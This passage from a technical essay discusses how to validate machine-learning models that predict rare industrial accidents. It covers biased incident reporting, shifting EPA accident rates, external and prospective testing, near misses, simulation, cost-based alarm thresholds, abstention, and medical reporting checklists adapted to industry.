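The gaps are larger for events that harm nobody. In *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, van der Schaaf and Kanse studied a Dutch chemical plant whose 200 employees filed about two reports a day and faced no punishment for reporting. The researchers noticed that hardly any reports described an operator's own mistake. They asked the operators on one of the plant's five shifts to keep confidential diaries for 15 working days, and 21 of the 24 took part.

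The operators recorded 33 mistakes that they had made and corrected. They would have reported only three (9%, Wilson interval 3–24%). If three similar shifts worked each day, the plant had about six unreported mistakes of this kind a day, three times its daily number of reports of all kinds.

The operators typically wrote that the problem was already known, that the system was not meant for such events, or that the mistake had no consequences. None mentioned fear or shame. Yet they judged the mistakes could have been as serious as the incidents they normally reported.

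This kind of bias changes what a model learns. Suppose half of all near misses begin with an operator's mistake, and employees report 9% of those and 60% of the rest. Only 13% of the reports will then involve a mistake, and a model trained on them will give operators' mistakes too little weight. Collecting more reports through the same system would not correct the bias.

### Old records and changing plants

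A small database often covers decades, and its oldest records describe plants that have since changed or closed. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires facilities with large amounts of certain hazardous chemicals to report accidents. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) lists 147 accidents at 12,396 facilities in 2014 and 81 at 11,510 facilities in 2023. The annual rate fell from 1.19 to 0.70 accidents per 100 facilities, so a model calibrated to 2014 would predict 1.7 times as many accidents in 2023 as occurred.

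The right adjustment depends on why the rate fell. EPA takes the decline as a sign that many facilities already had successful prevention programmes. If prevention improved equally everywhere, the model only needs a lower intercept. If companies replaced one dangerous type of equipment, the right weight for that feature has changed too, and the model needs retraining on newer cases.

Part of the fall may also come from late reports. Facilities have six months to report an accident, but Axios' *Some chemical accidents are reported too late* (2023) found that some take longer. If recent months without a report are labelled as months without an accident, the model will learn from wrong labels. Leaving out the latest months avoids this but also removes the most relevant data.

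Old accident records are harder to use after safety rules change. EPA changed its accident-prevention rules in 2017, 2019 and 2024, and in February 2026 it proposed reversing much of the 2024 version. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026) objects that EPA cannot judge the 2024 measures from accidents that happened before they took effect. A model trained on those accidents has the same limitation, because its data doesn't show how plants perform under the new rules.

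When accidents are rare, the effect of a safety rule can be impossible to detect. New Jersey has long required chemical plants to consider safer technologies. In 2019 EPA compared accident rates there with national ones and concluded that such requirements probably did not work. In 2022 it decided that New Jersey's count, zero to two accidents a year in the relevant industries, was too low to support any conclusion. The later view is right, because if a rule cut accidents from one a year to one every two years, it would take about 26 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if the old rate were known exactly.

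Engineers can give recent records more weight, but this reduces the effective sample size. If a database records two rare-class accidents a year for 20 years, and the weight of a record halves every five years, the 40 accidents provide about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. A time-ordered test can show whether the weighting improves predictions despite this loss.

### Testing at another site

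External validation tests a finished model, with its decision threshold and rules for filling in missing values already fixed, on cases from another source, site or period. The ammonia study falls short of this because the researchers chose the threshold using the test incidents.

Holding out some machines at known sites is a weaker test. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* keeps each machine's data in a single part of the split, but states that its results do not imply transfer to an unseen facility. The results also depend on operators logging every fault and on sensors staying calibrated. A new site can differ in both respects, and the French accident reports showed how much scores can fall when different people write the records.

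Testing a model at one external site is not enough to show how it will do at the next. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a medical reporting guideline, states, "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model." Suppose recall varies between plants with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. A test with 200 rare cases at one plant measures recall there to within about six points, but the difference in recall between that plant and another has a standard deviation of 14 points. Five plants with 40 cases each would be more informative.

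### Logging predictions before the outcome

A prospective trial is the most convincing test, because nobody can adjust the model to outcomes that have not happened yet. A simple version runs the model silently alongside the plant's normal safety system:

1. Freeze the model, the threshold and the definition of a serious incident.
2. Score every unit on a fixed schedule, using only the data available at that moment.
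3. Store each prediction with its date and inputs where nobody can edit it.
4. Have people who have not seen the predictions decide which incidents count.
5. Compare predictions and outcomes on a date set in advance.

The trial also exposes practical faults that a database hides, such as a laboratory result that arrives a week after the model needs it.

Hiding the model's alarms from operators during a trial matters because operators who act on an alarm can prevent the incident it predicted. Suppose 100 incidents would happen without the model, which flags 90 of them, and operators then prevent 72 of those 90. Only 28 incidents occur, of which the model flagged 18, so its recall appears to be 64% instead of 90%. The alarms for the 72 prevented incidents look like false alarms. If engineers retrain the model on these data, it will learn that the conditions it flagged are safe.

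Withholding a credible warning of an explosion would be hard to defend. During a trial, a safety engineer can review the highest predictions and act on them, provided that the log records each action. The cases in which the engineer acts need separate analysis.

### Waiting for 30 events

The main obstacle is time. If each plant has λ serious incidents a year, N plants will take about 30/(Nλ) years to produce 30 incidents. The table uses two annual rates per facility. The first, 0.70%, is the 2023 rate from EPA's figures. The second, 0.28%, is for accidents with effects outside the site and comes from the 335 such accidents between 2014 and 2023 that the Environmental Protection Network cites.

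| Plants in the trial | Wait for 30 reportable accidents | Wait for 30 with effects outside the site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,300 years | 10,700 years |
| 100 | 43 years | 107 years |
| 1,000 | 4.3 years | 11 years |
| All US facilities under the rule | 4 months | 11 months |

The actual wait for 30 events varies by chance by about 18% either way. Even that many events are enough to estimate a recall of 80% only to within 14 percentage points.

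A single plant therefore cannot validate a model of serious accidents, and neither can most companies. A trial could recruit plants with five times the average accident rate, which would cut the wait for enough accidents to a fifth, but its result would apply only to plants with similarly high rates. Models of common equipment faults take much less time to validate. For example, a fleet of 5,000 transformers with a fault rate of 0.5% a year would produce 30 faults in about 14 months.

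### Near misses as outcomes

Bridges, in *Gains from Getting Near Misses Reported*, estimates that about 100 near misses occur for every accident, although many companies receive less than one near-miss report per accident. At two a day, the Dutch plant would collect 30 reports in about two weeks.

Whether those 30 are useful depends on how a near miss is defined. Bridges defines it as a potentially damaging sequence of events that did no harm. In eMARS, a near miss at an EU site is any event that falls short of the Seveso criteria for a major accident, according to the Commission's Major Accident Hazards Bureau. That could include an accident that caused some damage. A model trained on events that fit one definition may not predict events that fit the other.

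Near misses also have to share causes with serious accidents. In *Forecasting of Major Incidents Based on Big Data of Near Misses*, Shin, Kim and colleagues examined about 40,000 fires a year in South Korea and data from liquefied natural gas plants. They found that severity was distributed similarly to Heinrich's law, a rule that each major accident comes with a certain number of minor accidents and near misses. They used this rule and neural networks to forecast major incidents.

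A steady ratio of minor to major incidents is not evidence that near misses help predict major incidents. If the two kinds happened independently, as slips on wet stairs and reactor explosions do, and each had a constant rate, their ratio would be steady in the long run. But counting the minor ones would not help predict when the next major one would happen.

A better test is to train a model on near misses of one kind, such as overpressure in a reactor, and check whether it ranks the few real accidents of that kind highly. If ten accidents all fall in the top fifth of its ranking, the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. If they are spread evenly through the ranking, near misses are a poor substitute for accidents as training data.

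### Simulated accidents

A simulation can produce as many accidents as an engineer wants, and the engineer knows the true risk. In *Methodology for Testing and Evaluation of Safety Analytics Approaches*, Paiva and Tewari (2022) built a simulator of work safety at ExxonMobil because there are too few real incidents to compare methods. They also thought it irresponsible to expose workers to a possibly inferior method in a live trial.

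Their simulator divides work into areas. Each day it draws a random number of tasks, makes some of them unsafe, and turns a few of the unsafe ones into incidents. The expected number of incidents is

tasks per day × share done unsafely × share of unsafe tasks that lead to an incident

For one area with the values 5, 0.45 and 0.02, this gives 0.045 incidents a day, or about 16 a year. The program then randomly assigns each incident a severity, from a near miss to several deaths. In the program, unsafe work becomes more common when nobody is watching and less common after an observer steps in. Paiva and Tewari used the program to compare ways of assigning five observers to seven areas, for example at random or according to the past month's incidents.

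The simulation shows that one year of real data reveals little about the underlying risk. In 100 runs without any intervention, the number of single-death incidents in that area mostly ranged from zero to three a year, although the risk was the same in every run. A manager who saw three deaths one year and none the next could easily credit the drop to a new safety method that had done nothing.

But the simulator cannot show that a method works in a real plant. Paiva and Tewari chose the parameters to be varied and state that these parameters do not represent any real workplace. They also assume that every incident and near miss is recorded, which the Dutch diaries contradict. The simulator is best used to rule out methods that fail even under favourable assumptions and to calculate how long a real trial would need to run.

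Sudarshan and Seider, in *Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0*, instead simulate two chemical reactors from their physical equations, adding random disturbances until a reactor drifts into a dangerous state. Ordinary runs would take too long to get there, so they divide the path to that state into stages, such as successive temperatures. Whenever a run reaches the next stage, the program saves the reactor's state and starts many new runs from there. If each of five stages has a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the one before, the whole path has a chance of one in 100,000, but the program has to simulate only one-in-ten events.

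The method also gives each saved state a probability of ending in danger. Sudarshan and Seider train models to predict this probability from temperature, concentrations and other measurements. They judge the models partly by the number and efficiency of the alarms the models would raise, which is closer to a plant's needs than average error alone.

Their test is probably somewhat too easy. They removed states with unusual probabilities before splitting the data, so the test set lacks them. They also split at random, although many states descend from the same earlier run. More importantly, the simulated reactor can fail only in ways that the equations and disturbances allow. A corroded pipe or a safety valve that someone has disabled will not appear unless the engineer adds it.

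### Expert review

Experienced engineers can review predictions when outcomes are lacking. They can spot a feature that would not be available in time, or an alarm that makes no physical sense. The review is more informative if they rate the cases before seeing the model's predictions, and if the cases include some the model classified as safe.

A model can agree with experts and still be inaccurate, because both can be wrong about a type of accident that neither has seen. Experts also disagree with each other, as the specialists who coded the Japanese gas incidents did. In 2022, EPA found that New Jersey had too few accidents to analyse, and relied on case studies, its own technical judgement and the views of researchers and the federal Chemical Safety Board. Four years later, it proposed to drop most of the resulting requirements because no specific data showed that they worked. Expert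 review can justify trying a model, but it will not settle whether the model prevents accidents.

### A threshold from the costs

If the predicted probabilities are accurate, costs determine the decision threshold. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the extra loss from a miss compared with a true alarm. Raising an alarm is worthwhile when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, so the threshold is

t = F / (F + M)

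Suppose an unnecessary inspection costs $5,000 and a missed failure costs $2 million more than one caught in time. Inspection is then worthwhile when the probability of failure exceeds 5,000/2,005,000, or about 0.25%. If inspections prevent only half of the failures they should, the expected saving falls to $1 million and the threshold rises to about 0.5%.

At these costs, the model at the start of this section is worth using when one case in 1,000 is dangerous. Although 98% of its alarms are false, the 1.8% probability of danger after an alarm is well above the 0.25% threshold. If the plant has one serious failure in ten years, or one in 36,500 scores, that probability falls to 0.05%. Over those ten years, the plant would spend about $9 million on false alarms to save an expected $1.8 million.

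In the ammonia study, the network's usefulness depends on how bad a missed fatal accident is compared with a false alarm. At the threshold of 0.317, the network missed six of the 14 fatal accidents and raised 20 false alarms. Never raising an alarm would miss all 14, and flagging every incident would raise 114 false alarms. The network is therefore better than never raising an alarm only if a miss is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm (20/8), and better than flagging every incident only if a miss is less than about 16 times as bad (94/6). If a miss is worse than that, treating every ammonia release as potentially fatal is safer, unless a lower threshold does better.

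Cost-based thresholds are often so low that few databases have enough cases to check the model's calibration there. Checking a predicted probability of 0.25% takes about 6,400 cases under the earlier rule of 16 rare cases per group. The cost of a false alarm also rises with the number of alarms, since operators who have seen 200 false ones may ignore the next alarm. A plant that can investigate only 20 alarms a year should set the threshold to produce about 20, then decide whether recall at that threshold is high enough to justify using the model.

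### When the model should give way

A model should abstain when a case is unlike its training data. For a rockburst model, that could be a case with a higher stress than any in the training data. For an accident model, it could be a substance with no records, or a report with most of its fields empty. A model should also abstain when its prediction is too uncertain to determine the right decision.

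A model that can abstain from a prediction needs a fallback, usually an engineering rule or a person. Researchers should then score the model and the fallback together, because a model that abstains on all the hard cases will look better than it is if it is scored only on the rest.

Where a physical limit or a legal requirement already exists, the model can add alarms but should not cancel any. Suppose a pressure limit catches 70% of dangerous cases with a false-alarm rate of 2%, and a model catches half of the rest with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Using both raises recall to 85% and the false-alarm rate to about 7%. If the model could cancel the limit's alarms, its errors could remove existing protection, and a few dozen past cases are too few to show that cancelling alarms would be safe. If the model cannot raise recall without producing too many alarms, the plant should use the existing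 limit or requirement alone.

### Guidance on reporting and appraisal

The most detailed current guidance comes from medicine. *TRIPOD+AI*, by Collins and colleagues, is a checklist of 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should report. *PROBAST+AI*, by Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), has 34 questions for judging whether such a study is sound, 16 about developing the model and 18 about testing it. Both cover regression as well as machine learning.

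Most of the questions apply directly to industrial models:

| Topic | TRIPOD+AI: what to report | PROBAST+AI: what to check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sources, dates and how representative they are | Whether inclusions and exclusions gave a representative data set |
| Features | How and when researchers measured them | Whether they are available when the model is meant to be used |
| Sample size | How researchers arrived at it, for training and testing | Whether it was reasonable |
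| Class imbalance | Methods used, and any recalibration | Whether the test data were free of any correction for imbalance |
| Testing | Differences between training and test data | Whether researchers avoided leakage and repeated every modelling step when resampling |
| Results | Confidence intervals, and the reasons for any threshold | Whether calibration, ranking and net benefit were evaluated appropriately |

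Net benefit is the number of true alarms minus the number of false alarms, with the false alarms weighted by their relative cost, divided by the number of cases tested. The ammonia study's cost comparison is this kind of calculation.

Asking these questions would have revealed several problems in the studies described earlier, such as using evacuation numbers as an input and including artificial rockbursts in a test set. Collins and colleagues also ask researchers to say where readers can find the protocol, registration, data and code, or to state that there was no protocol or registration. They ask how users should handle poor or missing inputs, and a rule for abstaining belongs in the answer.

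Engineers have to adapt some items in the medical checklist. "Treatments received" becomes the safety measures and repairs in place, and hospitals become sites. The items on health inequalities and patient involvement have no exact equivalent, though workers and neighbours have an interest in which accidents a model misses. An industrial checklist would also need explicit questions about exposure, unreported incidents and changes in reporting rules, because it can't assume that cases without an accident were counted, whereas medical studies can usually count the patients who stayed well.
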